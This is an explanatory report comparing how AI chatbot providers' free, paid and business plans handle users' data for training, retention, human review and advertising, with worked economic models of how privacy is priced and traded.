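# Pay-for-privacy tiers in AI products and their distributional effects

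## What people give up for free or cheaper AI

The companies behind AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude usually offer a free plan, one or more monthly subscriptions for individuals, and contracts for organisations. These tiers differ in how much a customer may use, which model answers, and what the company may do with the customer's conversations. "Pay-for-privacy" describes arrangements in which free or cheap plans protect privacy less than more expensive plans or business contracts. The practice is older than chatbots, since European news sites and social networks had already offered people a choice between paying a fee and being tracked.

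A consumer plan is a free or paid subscription that a provider offers to individuals under consumer terms. A business plan runs under commercial terms, and the provider usually does not train on the customer's data unless the customer agrees. Developers who want to use a model in their own software send requests through an API, an interface between programs. They usually pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word.

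### How a conversation becomes data

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the app sends it to the provider's servers, where a model generates a reply, and the provider stores the exchange. OpenAI may use material including prompts, responses, images and files to improve its models. Providers may also collect data on what people do with a reply. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers keep their code, may collect interaction data from its AI coding assistant, Copilot, including the suggestions a programmer accepted or changed, the code around the cursor, file names, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A correction shows where the model went wrong and often supplies a better answer.

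A provider has two reasons to accept user data in place of money. The computing power for each reply costs the provider money, and a free user's data can repay part of it. The data is also hard to find elsewhere. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study of six US developers' privacy policies, note that developers admit to having scraped as much English-language text from the web as they can, which leaves their own customers as a new source. GitHub reports that after it began using data from Microsoft employees, programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages, though its announcement gives no figures. If gains like that attract users, who then generate more data, the provider has what the industry calls a data flywheel.

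### Training, retention, human review and advertising

A chatbot can use a person's data in at least four ways, and a plan may stop one and allow the rest.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its later answers. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets before training. Training is hard to reverse. Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learnt from it, and OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations.

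Retention is how long the provider keeps a conversation. It matters even if the provider does not train on the conversation, because hackers can steal stored chats and courts or police can demand them. The period can depend on the training setting. For example, Anthropic keeps new or resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not.

In human review, a provider's staff or contractors read users' conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT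 conversations* that the contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes hints at where the user lives. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

Companies that put ads in AI products can use people's conversations to choose which ads to show them. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. The worry is more about inference than disclosure. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Jennifer King describes a system that classes a person who asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly dinners as medically vulnerable. The person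 then sees ads for medicines, and the classification could eventually reach an insurer. King presents this as a realistic scenario, not a documented case, and OpenAI says its ads may not appear near health topics.

Google treats the four uses of Gemini chats differently. According to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a digest of Google's help pages by the community site anoni.net, when an adult with a personal account turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google stops training on that person's future chats unless the person sends feedback. It still keeps each chat for 72 hours and may have people read chats to protect the service and its users. It keeps the chats reviewers read for up to three years. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, whether the setting is on or off.

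ChatGPT divides the uses of data differently. Its Temporary Chat mode keeps conversations out of training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Subscribers to the paid Plus plan see no ads, but OpenAI may train on their chats until they opt out. Users seem to distinguish between these uses. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) ran a choice experiment with 1,999 US users, who valued keeping human readers out of their conversations more than keeping the conversations out of training.

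### The forms the trade takes

The simplest case is a free plan whose provider trains on users' conversations by default. If a job applicant pastes her CV into ChatGPT Free and asks for a cover letter, OpenAI may train on her employment history unless she has found the "Improve the model for everyone" setting and turned it off, which she can do for free.

Many customers are more surprised that some paid consumer plans also train on their data by default. OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* lists Plus and Pro alongside Free as plans on which data sharing starts switched on. Anthropic uses one training setting for Claude Free and the paid Pro and Max plans. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of Copilot Free, Pro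 and Pro+ users who had not opted out. A freelance programmer who pays monthly for Copilot Pro therefore gets more use of the product but the same training default as a free user.

Business plans reverse that default. If a bookkeeper pastes a client's invoices into ChatGPT Business to find an error, OpenAI does not train on them unless her firm has opted in. If she finishes the job on her own Plus account, the consumer default applies to the same invoices.

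Last, a provider may offer an explicit reward for sharing data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* offers eligible API customers free daily tokens on traffic they agree to share, up to 1 million a day across its larger models and 10 million across its smaller ones. Customers in the two lowest usage tiers can get up to a quarter of those amounts. If the customer is a one-person company with a homework-help app, the company saves money by sharing what pupils write. OpenAI requires the customer to confirm that it has permission to share the data, so the company that gets the reward is also responsible for getting permission. In September 2026, Meta cut the price of its Muse Spark 1.3 model by more than 90% for users who let it collect their conversations, as 현 (2026) reported in *메타, AI 모델 '대화 데이터 수집' 동의하면 비용 90% 깎아준다*, an article in the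 South Korean newspaper ETNews. 현 interprets the discount as a response to users' refusals to share data, which had made training data harder to obtain.

### Terms from economics and data protection

Versioning means selling several versions of a product so that buyers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. Publishers do this with hardbacks and paperbacks. An AI provider can vary the message limit, the ads or the handling of data, and customers who care most about one of these choose the more expensive plan.

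Under opt-out, the provider uses the data unless the user objects, while under opt-in it does so only if the user agrees. Which one applies depends on the plan's training default, meaning what happens to the data of someone who changes no setting. Companies and critics can still disagree about how to classify a policy. Anthropic says users of its consumer plans choose to allow training, while King and colleagues classify the same policy as opt-out. The classification matters because most people leave defaults alone.

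Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get a privacy protection, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give up one they already have. The two amounts can differ widely for the same person and the same data, so it matters whether the person starts with the protection. A developer on the free Gemini API outside Europe must start paying to keep her prompts out of Google's product development, so her choice reflects willingness to pay. OpenAI's API customers start with the protection and receive tokens for giving it up, so their choice reflects willingness to accept.

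A data externality is the effect that one person's data sharing has on other people. It can be good, as when one programmer's corrections improve the suggestions everyone receives. It can also be bad, as when a woman asks for advice about her brother's drinking and shares facts about him without his consent. King and colleagues warn that models trained on enough personal data can draw inferences even about people who have never used an AI model.

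### What makes the trade a good or a bad one

Judging these arrangements requires knowing who pays, who is exposed, and who gets a worse service for refusing to share data, since these may not be the people who benefit. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company may use what unpaid users submit to develop its products, including those it sells to enterprises, but it does not use paid customers' prompts to improve products. What free users submit can therefore contribute to products for customers whose own prompts are not used this way. How much this matters depends on how often sharing data leads to harm and whether people with less money are in fact the ones on the weaker terms.

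Agreement to these terms should be informed and free. To be informed, people have to know roughly what the provider does. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to establish that for six companies, and a person who works with the prompts in OpenAI's review project told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. To agree freely, people have to be able to refuse without losing too much, and what they lose varies widely. Copilot users who opt out of training lose no features. ChatGPT Free users who opt out of ads get fewer messages a day. Gemini users who turn off Keep Activity stop the training but also lose their saved chat history, and Google's help pages list no way to opt out of training and keep the history.

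The data also changes a provider's incentives. A company that earns more from each extra conversation has a reason to set permissive defaults, keep chats for longer, and perhaps design a product that people confide in. But the same data can make the product safer. Internal documents that Cox saw show contractors teaching ChatGPT to flatter its users less and to stop presenting itself as human, and Anthropic gives safety improvements as one reason for its five-year retention period. Whether the good incentive outweighs the bad one depends partly on how much conversations improve a model, since a provider that gains little from them has little reason to push for more.

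### Access for those who cannot pay, or privacy for those who can

One argument for the trade is that it gives people access to AI they could not otherwise have. OpenAI argues that ads help pay for the large, continuing infrastructure spending that its Free and Go plans require, and so broaden access to better models. Few people pay for AI themselves. *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, put the share of US households paying for personal use at 3%. For someone who cannot afford a tutor or a lawyer, a free chatbot may be worth far more than the privacy of most of the questions they ask it. Another argument is that users' conversations improve the product. Microsoft, in a passage quoted by King and colleagues, says that more varied conversations help its Copilot chatbot serve regional languages and cultures. A model that learnt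 only from customers who could afford the top plan might serve everyone else worse.

The argument is stronger for advertising than for training, because ad revenue can directly fund free use. ChatGPT does not strictly require free users to permit training, since they can opt out and keep the service. Training is also on by default for paying Plus subscribers.

On the opposite view, the trade makes privacy something only some people can afford. King and colleagues describe a "two-tiered system" in which businesses have chat privacy from the start, while consumers must opt out to get it, if they can get it at all. They want policymakers to require opt-in for everyone. The same monthly fee takes a larger share of a small income, so poorer people face more pressure to accept the weaker terms. Cox notes that people often use ChatGPT as a therapist. Those who do so because they cannot pay for a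 human one would be disclosing some of the most sensitive information under the weakest protections.

Paid consumer plans also allow training on users' data by default, so the current written terms separate individuals from organisations more clearly than rich from poor. Defenders of the tiers can therefore argue that price is not the main dividing line. Their argument is weaker in practice if better-off people are more likely to find the opt-out or to have a business account through their employer.

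Much of the disagreement is about what would happen to free plans if providers could not use the data. If the plans would survive unchanged, the access argument loses most of its support. If providers would shrink or withdraw them, that loss counts against forbidding the trade. Google's API terms provide a small real example. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies its paid-tier data protections even to free use, so free access without product-improvement use of the data does exist. But developers whose apps serve users in those countries are not allowed to run them on the free tier.

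## What AI providers offer at each price

Almost all that outsiders know about the terms of AI products comes from the companies' own privacy policies, help pages, price lists and in-app settings. Two academic audits have reviewed this material systematically.

King and colleagues chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety and security. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked from the sign-up screens, chat window and settings. They sorted the provisions by hand into categories taken mostly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's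 work.

They concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, so that finding rests on a notice in the chat window of its Nova chatbot. The paper's text reports no clear way to opt out of Google's training, but its summary table lists one, perhaps because a single Google setting controls several things. The companies also differ in what they train on by default. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers and addresses before training and excludes the contents of uploaded files, while Google says it may train on uploaded files.

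Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, reviewed their policies, help pages, and in-app notices and switches as they stood between 1 and 23 February 2026. For each service, the audit records whether training on user data is on by default, how a user turns it off, and what the user loses by doing so, since opting out can be free and still remove a feature. Where a company's material was unclear, Christakis reported that as a finding rather than guessing.

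Neither audit could observe what the companies do on their own servers, so neither would detect a company that kept training on the chats of people who had opted out. Both also focus mainly on products for individuals. Christakis left out business contracts and APIs, and King and colleagues relied on the companies' own statements that they exclude enterprise data from training.

### The terms side by side

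The table combines the audits with the companies' own pages. The ChatGPT rows mostly follow OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and the prices are US prices from *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its cheapest subscription. The retention period for OpenAI's API comes from a model fact sheet, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The rows for the Gemini app, Grok and DeepSeek show what Christakis found in February 2026, except for Gemini's 18-month period, which comes from King and colleagues.

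| Plan and monthly price | Training default | How to refuse | Retention and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free ($0), Go ($8), Plus ($20), Pro ($200) | On | Free switch; chat history stays | Saved chats stay until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu (per user) | Off | No action needed | The organisation can set its own retention rules |
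| OpenAI API (by the token) | Off | No action needed; the account owner may opt in | Logs for 30 days; none for customers OpenAI approves |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max (free or subscription) | On | Free switch; chat history stays | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Claude for Work, Government, Education, and API | Off | No action needed | Separate commercial terms |
| Gemini app (free or subscription) | On | Turn off Keep Activity and lose saved history | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years for chats that staff review |
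| Gemini API, unpaid | On, except in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Pay | Developers may not use it for apps that serve users in those places |
| Gemini API, paid (by the token) | Off | No action needed | Google applies the same protections to free use in those places |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ (free or subscription) | On since 24 April 2026 | Free switch; no loss of features | Covers code snippets as well as prompts |
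| Grok on X and on its own site | On | Separate settings on each | 30 days for private and deleted chats |
| DeepSeek Chat | Policy allows training; default unclear | Policy grants a right to refuse but does not clearly describe how | Policy does not say clearly what refusing costs |

Some entries are less certain than they look in a table. OpenAI's help page lists Free, Plus and Pro as the plans with data sharing on by default. It does not mention Go, although Christakis lists Go with the others. OpenAI has also changed the Pro plan since the launch announcement. Its current ChatGPT plan list, *Pricing*, gives a starting price for Pro and offers either 5 or 20 times the usage of Plus.

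Grok has the most complicated terms. A person who uses it both on the social network X and on its own site has to opt out of training in two settings. In January 2026, X changed its terms to include prompts and outputs in a user's "content", which it has a licence to use "for any purpose", including training. Based on the contract's wording, Christakis thinks a licence this broad appears to undercut the opt-out, but reports no case in which X trained on the chats of someone who had opted out.

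### What an opt-out leaves open

OpenAI says that if a user who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it may train on the entire conversation. A thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation about leaving a spouse could therefore make all of it available for training. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, which explains it on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out. Google also makes an exception for feedback, and Anthropic keeps feedback for five years.

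The companies have a reason for the rule, since a rating is hard to interpret without the conversation that led to it. OpenAI presents the rating as something the user chooses to give. But a person who taps a thumb is probably commenting on one reply, and may not remember, or may never have read, that the tap lets the company use the conversation above it. OpenAI is more careful with developers. In the Playground, where API customers try out models, it shows the thumbs-down button only if the account's owner has turned on feedback sharing, which is off by default.

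Other exceptions depend on the product. OpenAI has separate controls for voice conversations and for the wider programming environment that its coding tool Codex works in, so the main ChatGPT switch does not cover everything. People who join its Trusted Access programmes, which allow more sensitive cybersecurity work, agree that OpenAI may train on those sessions even with the switch off. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. The safety exceptions are easier to defend than the feedback rule, because without them a person trying to misuse a model could opt out of the company's efforts to learn from the attempt.

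### Whether the money buys privacy

Paying more for a consumer plan mostly buys more use of better models, rather than more protection against training on the user's data. A ChatGPT Pro subscriber pays $2,400 a year and gets the same default training setting as a free user, with the same free option to turn training off. A free user who opts out is therefore better protected against training than a Pro subscriber who doesn't.

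The larger difference is between consumer terms and business terms. King and colleagues write that "paying customers" have chat privacy by default, but their evidence concerns enterprise customers, not the many people who pay for a personal subscription. Compared with a consumer plan with training switched off, a business plan saves users from having to find the setting and lets an administrator control retention for everyone at once. It adds little protection against training for individuals who already know about the setting, but those who don't may have no such protection without it.

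Business terms can also be cheap, because they cover the API, which anyone who can write a little software can use. A later price list from OpenAI gives GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at $0.10 per million tokens sent and $0.50 per million received. Someone who sent a million tokens in a month (about 750,000 words) and received half a million back would pay 35 cents, and OpenAI would not train on any of it by default. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month and has to opt out of training. People who can't write software can use an app that somebody else has built on the API, but then the app's maker sees their conversations and sets its own terms.

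Under strict pay-for-privacy, a person can stop the use of their data only by paying. The clearest case is the unpaid Gemini API outside Europe, which has no opt-out setting. Most other plans in the table let anyone opt out for free.

The Gemini app fits neither description, since users can refuse without paying but must give up saved chat history. Christakis describes this as a design that ties everyday usability to wider processing. Google applies the same setting to consumer subscribers, so buying a subscription does not remove the problem.

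### Advertising

Payment matters more for advertising than for training, because OpenAI shows ads only on its Free and Go plans. The company has expanded the ads beyond the United States, and the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in October, in *OpenAI* (2026), that OpenAI was bringing them to 26 more countries.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, Free users who refuse ads may get fewer messages and lose access to image generation and deep research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web. When they reach a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering to upgrade the plan or turn ads back on. Users can also avoid ads by using temporary chats, where OpenAI does not show them.

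Go subscribers have fewer ways to avoid ads than Free users. Go costs $8 a month and allows ten times as many messages as Free, but it has no ad-free option. To get rid of ads, subscribers can pay $12 more a month for Plus or return to Free and accept a lower message limit in exchange for no ads. When the test began, Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Go users could also trade messages for an ad-free service, but OpenAI's help page now restricts that option to Free. Go therefore comes close to strict pay-for-privacy for someone who needs its higher message limit.

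How much privacy is at stake depends on the personalisation setting. With personalisation off, OpenAI stops using past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads to choose new ones, but it still uses the current conversation and basic context such as general location. In an ordinary chat, the only free setting that stops this is the ad-free version. If a Go subscriber with personalisation off asks for help choosing a mattress, a mattress ad can still appear under the answer, but last month's chat about debts should not affect which ad appears.

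Accounts differ on whether personalisation starts on or off. Christakis found it on by default in the February test. In *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, the security news site Help Net Security describes a later arrangement in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalised ads begin. The two accounts may describe different countries or stages of the rollout. OpenAI says personalised ads are not initially available in the EEA or Switzerland.

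The other four services in Christakis's audit present their chatbots as free of ads. Christakis cautions that these positions may not last as the pressure to earn money grows. They benefit users today, but a company can drop them by revising its terms.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic revised its training policy in September 2025. Until then, the policy allowed training on consumer chats only if the user had opted in, so free Claude users had much the same training default as business customers. This bears on whether free plans depend on users' data, but it does not show that Anthropic could have afforded to run a free plan without default training indefinitely or with many more users.

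On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for Claude Free, Pro and Max, including use of its programming tool Claude Code through those accounts. The announcement, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, including API access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic described the change as giving consumers a choice. New users would make it while signing up, and existing users would see a pop-up window. The company first set a deadline of 28 September and then moved it to 8 October (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). After the deadline, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

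Anthropic's pop-up required users to accept the new terms and included a switch for allowing training, labelled "Help improve Claude". According to Christakis, the switch was on by default, and people who accepted the terms without turning it off had consented to training. To refuse, users had to notice the switch, understand it and turn it off before accepting.

Like King and colleagues, other outside observers called this an opt-out. Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, Wheeler (2025) described a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The law firm Goldfarb told clients in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that users had to opt out if they did not want their data used in training.

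Anthropic had some basis for calling this a "choice". In an ordinary opt-out, the company enrols people by default and most never see the setting. Anthropic showed the setting to every continuing user, and Christakis counts it among the more visible opt-out routes in the audit. People who ignored the pop-up and stopped using Claude did not become a source of training data, because the terms applied only to new or resumed chats. But the preset decided the outcome for anyone who clicked through without reading, so this was still an opt-out. "Choice" would have been more accurate if the pop-up had offered two equally prominent buttons with nothing selected in advance.

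The switch also sets retention, which is five years with training on and 30 days otherwise. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training and, Christakis notes, also overrides the five-year period. Resuming an old chat brings it under the new terms. If someone wrote about a miscarriage in Claude in early 2025 and went back to that chat in November with the switch on, the conversation would move from 30-day to five-year retention. Anthropic's reasons for the longer period, model development and safety, explain why it wants data from people who agree. But a user might be happy to help train a model and still not want a company to hold the record for five years, and the switch does not offer that option.

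### A price in tokens

Most plans don't put a price on users' data. OpenAI comes closer with its programme of free daily tokens for API customers who share data, because the tokens have list prices. According to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*, the programme began in December 2024 and was due to end in April 2025, but OpenAI extended it and promised 30 days' notice before ending it. The full allowance is 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Customers in usage tiers 1 and 2 get a quarter of that.

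The most OpenAI can forgo is the price of the full free allowance on the most expensive eligible models. On the developers' price list, also called *Pricing*, these are o1 among the larger models, at $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.6 Terra among the smaller ones, at $12. This maximum assumes that every free token is output, which costs more than input. No customer could reach it, because a model has to receive a prompt before it can reply. The last two rows below use newer or cheaper models and assume that three in four tokens are input.

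| Case | Larger models | Smaller models | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, usage tiers 3 to 5 | 1 million × $60 = $60 | 10 million × $12 = $120 | $180 |
| Ceiling, usage tiers 1 and 2 | 0.25 million × $60 = $15 | 2.5 million × $12 = $30 | $45 |
| Mixed use of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tiers 3 to 5 | $11.25 | $45 | $56.25 |
| Mixed use of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, tiers 3 to 5 | $11.25 | $4.50 | $15.75 |

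If a request would take a customer past the day's free allowance, OpenAI charges for the whole request, which keeps free usage within the limit. In OpenAI's example, a customer who has used 975,000 tokens and sends a 30,000-token request pays for all 30,000.

The $180 is the most that one customer's data for a day could cost OpenAI, and the real cost is probably much lower. OpenAI loses the list price only on tokens the customer would otherwise have bought. On the rest, it loses the cost of running the model, which is presumably lower. If a small firm uses the free tokens for experiments it would never have paid for, OpenAI loses no sales and only has to cover the computing.

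The payment limit is a poor guide to what the data is worth. OpenAI might gain far more than $180 from a day of unusually good data, or it might gain less and run the programme partly to attract developers. A firm that accepts the offer shows that the least it would take for its data is no more than the tokens are worth to it, which may be much less than their list price. A firm that refuses either found the offer too low or lacked permission to share its users' conversations.

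The payment also depends little on the data shared. OpenAI gives the same allowance for traffic from a shopping assistant as from a tutoring app. It asks customers not to share sensitive or confidential information, so the price isn't meant to cover the conversations people would most want to protect. Traffic beyond the allowance earns nothing, so a company that shared 100 million tokens a day on the smaller models would receive 10 million free, which cuts the most it could earn from $12 to $1.20 per million tokens shared.

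OpenAI's pricing for fine-tuned versions of its o4-mini model, which customers have adapted to their own purposes, comes closer to a direct price for data. Customers who agreed to share data when creating their model pay $8 per million output tokens instead of $16, and $2 per million input tokens instead of $4. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, so few firms will ever be offered this discount. OpenAI also chose the size of the discount, and a smaller one might have persuaded many of the same customers to share their data.

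## What economic theory says about selling privacy

OpenAI's free tokens and discounts put a rough price on data. Economists have studied why a company would sell a private plan alongside a cheaper one that uses customers' data, and who gains when it does. They have mostly used models of search engines, social networks and online shops, and their answers depend heavily on whether one person's data reveals something about other people.

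### Why a provider might sell both plans

A hypothetical AI provider has 100 potential customers a month. Twenty are professionals, who would pay up to $30 for a service that does not train on their conversations and $12 less for one that does. The other 80 are casual users, who would pay up to $3 for the private service and nothing for one that trains on their conversations. Each customer costs the provider $2 in computing, and each customer's conversations are worth $8 to it as training data. The provider cannot tell the two groups apart, so it offers everyone the same prices and lets them choose.

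If it sells only a private plan, its best price is $30. The casual users stay away, and it makes $28 on each professional.

A free plan that trains on conversations changes this. A casual user gets a service worth $3 and loses $3 of privacy, so she breaks even and, by assumption, signs up. The provider makes $6 on her. But professionals can take the free plan too, and it is worth $18 to them ($30 minus $12 of lost privacy). They will buy the private plan only if it leaves them at least that well off, so the provider can charge no more than $12 for it.

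| What the provider sells | Who signs up | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Private plan at $30 | 20 professionals | 20 × $28 = $560 |
| Private plan at $3 | Everyone | 100 × $1 = $100 |
| Free training plan | Everyone | 100 × $6 = $600 |
| Free training plan and private plan at $12 | 80 casual users on free, 20 professionals on private | 80 × $6 + 20 × $10 = $680 |

The provider earns the most by selling both plans, even though it gives up $18 on every professional. The professionals save $360 in total, more than the $120 increase in the provider's profit. The casual users get access worth exactly what they give up, so they gain nothing, although their data makes everyone else's gain possible. If they minded training a little less, they would gain too.

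The result depends on how much the data is worth. If it were worth less than $6.50 per user, the provider would earn more by dropping the free plan and charging professionals $30. If it were worth more than $12, the provider would earn more by training on everyone's data and selling no private plan.

Companies used this kind of versioning before chatbots. *Competing with Privacy* (Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, 2015) describes how Amazon took $15 off its Kindle tablets and $20 off its e-readers for buyers who accepted targeted ads on the device. The closest parallel among AI products is the unpaid Gemini API outside Europe.

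Because ChatGPT users can opt out of training for free, OpenAI can't charge professionals $12 for that protection. In the example, a free plan with a free opt-out still covers its costs if at least a quarter of its users leave training on, since each user costs $2 and each one who leaves training on supplies $8 of data.

### When people misjudge what they give up

Now suppose that training costs each casual user $5, but she still believes it costs her $3, perhaps because she has not thought about a data breach. She signs up as before and loses $2 without knowing it. The 80 casual users lose $160 in total, and the provider still earns $680.

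If casual users knew the true cost, they would refuse the free plan. The provider could pay people $2 a month to join it, but professionals could claim the $2 as well, so the price of the private plan would have to fall to $10, and profit would be only $480. The provider would earn more by closing the free plan and charging professionals $30 again. Professionals therefore get the cheap private plan only because casual users underestimate the cost of the free one.

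The provider and the professionals together gain $480 from the free plan, which is more than the casual users lose. The total turns negative only if the true cost of training is above $9. At a true cost of $5, someone who judges the plan by total gains and losses would keep it, but someone else might reject it because the people with the least to spend bear a loss they don't see so that others can pay less.

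### How other people's sharing lowers the price of privacy

The example above assumes that a person's data reveals nothing about anybody else. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, a platform pays people for data and uses it to predict something about each of them, such as their preferences. People resemble one another, so data from one person also improves the platform's guesses about others. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) describes a real case in which MIT students predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their Facebook friends.

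A simplified version with two users, Ana and Ben, shows the effect on prices. The traits that interest the platform have a correlation of 0.8 between them, and each would lose $10 of privacy if the platform learnt everything about them. The square of the correlation, 0.64, is the share of the uncertainty about Ben that Ana's data removes. Once Ana has shared, Ben has lost $6.40 whatever he does. Sharing his own data costs him only what is left:

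$10 × (1 − 0.64) = $3.60

Ben will accept any payment above $3.60, and so will Ana if Ben shares. Suppose the platform values full information about each of them at $6. It pays $7.20 for information worth $12 and gains $4.80. Ana and Ben together lose privacy worth $20 and receive $7.20, so they end up $12.80 worse off. Counting the platform's gain, the total loss is $8.

Without the correlation, the platform would not buy the data, because it would have to pay $10 for something it values at $6. Even with the correlation, it would not buy from Ana alone. Her data would give it $6 of information about her and $3.84 about Ben, a total of $9.84, but she would demand $10. Buying from both is worthwhile only because each person's sharing lowers the price the other will accept.

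In the published model, the data contains random noise, so one person's data is a poorer substitute for another's and prices fall less. With a correlation of 0.8, the price drops to about 55% of what a person would demand if nobody else shared, compared with 36% without noise. In both cases, the platform pays for the extra information that a person's own data leaks, and there is less of it as more people share.

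In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people accept low prices for their data even though they value privacy highly, because refusing would protect so little of it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore conclude that people's willingness to hand over data for little or nothing does not necessarily mean they place a low value on privacy, although economists have sometimes read it that way.

In a second possible outcome, nobody shares. If Ana expects Ben to refuse, sharing would cost her the full $10, so she turns down $3.60, and Ben reasons the same way. At any price between $3.60 and $10, both outcomes are stable. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer people to the outcome it prefers.

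Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, work out what it would cost a company to rule out the other outcome. The company can "divide and conquer" by paying the first person enough to share regardless of what anyone else does, and each later person only for the additional loss. For Ana and Ben this costs $13.60, more than the $12 the data is worth, so the platform would not buy. With many users, the extra cost per person shrinks towards zero, so people's ability, in principle, to hold out together would be little obstacle to a company with millions of users.

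The overall loss also requires that some people value their privacy more than the platform values their data, and that their data is linked to other people's. If Ana and Ben each stood to lose only $5, sharing would produce an overall gain of $2. The platform would gain $8.40 after paying each of them only $1.80, and Ana and Ben together would end up $6.40 worse off. If the data of people with strong privacy concerns were not linked to anyone else's, they could refuse to sell it, and the market would work well.

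As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that would transform the data before passing it on, so that what Ana shares no longer reveals anything about Ben. But the intermediary would need Ben's data to know what to remove, so people who refuse to share with the platform would have to share with the intermediary instead. The paper leaves open how to make the intermediary trustworthy.

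### Why consent may not be enough

Clearer privacy notices may not stop companies from collecting too much data. In a model by Choi and colleagues, one company sells a subscription and earns extra money from subscribers' data, some of which also reveals things about people who do not subscribe. The company collects too much data even though the model assumes that consumers understand everything.

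The cause is again that cancelling brings limited relief, since someone who cancels still suffers from what the company infers from everyone else's data. The company therefore need not lower its price by the full amount of the privacy loss it imposes. The excessive collection disappears when Choi and colleagues consider data that benefits non-subscribers instead of harming them.

They then consider a rule that requires opt-in consent for sensitive data, which a company can defeat with a discount. A company that wants to charge $20 and collect the data can raise the price to $25 and offer $5 off to anyone who consents. If the discount covers a customer's extra loss from consenting when everyone else already has, everybody consents. The company then collects the same data and earns the same profit as it would without the rule.

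Banning the discount helps because people then have no reason to consent to something that only hurts them. It may not help enough when the data also improves the service they receive, because each person weighs that benefit against a loss that other people's consent has already mostly caused. For data with strong externalities that the service does not need, Choi and colleagues suggest that an outright ban may be necessary.

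Meta's price cut of more than 90% for users who let it collect their conversations has the form of such a discount. It would work as the model describes only if Meta set the full price higher than it would have without the offer. If Meta would have charged the full price anyway, users who accept the discount save money and those who refuse are no worse off.

### Whether competition protects privacy

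People who care about privacy might move to a company that offers it. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane study this with two companies, each of which chooses a price and how far to exploit its users' information, for example by letting advertisers target them. Users see these choices, pick a company, and then decide how much information to give it. They give less to a company that exploits it more.

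Usually, one of the two companies protects privacy and charges for its service, while the other exploits data and subsidises its users. The paper's rough example, from 2014, is Microsoft, which charged for its online office software and did not use the contents for advertising, and Google, which offered a free rival funded by ads. The data-funded company earns more when users are willing to pay little for the service, and the company that protects privacy earns more when they are willing to pay a lot.

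Tougher competition does not always mean more privacy. When users are more alike, companies have less room to specialise and must compete harder for the same people. If those users are not willing to pay much, companies tend to cut prices and exploit more data to make up the lost revenue. Users are still better off, because they gain more from the lower prices than they lose in privacy.

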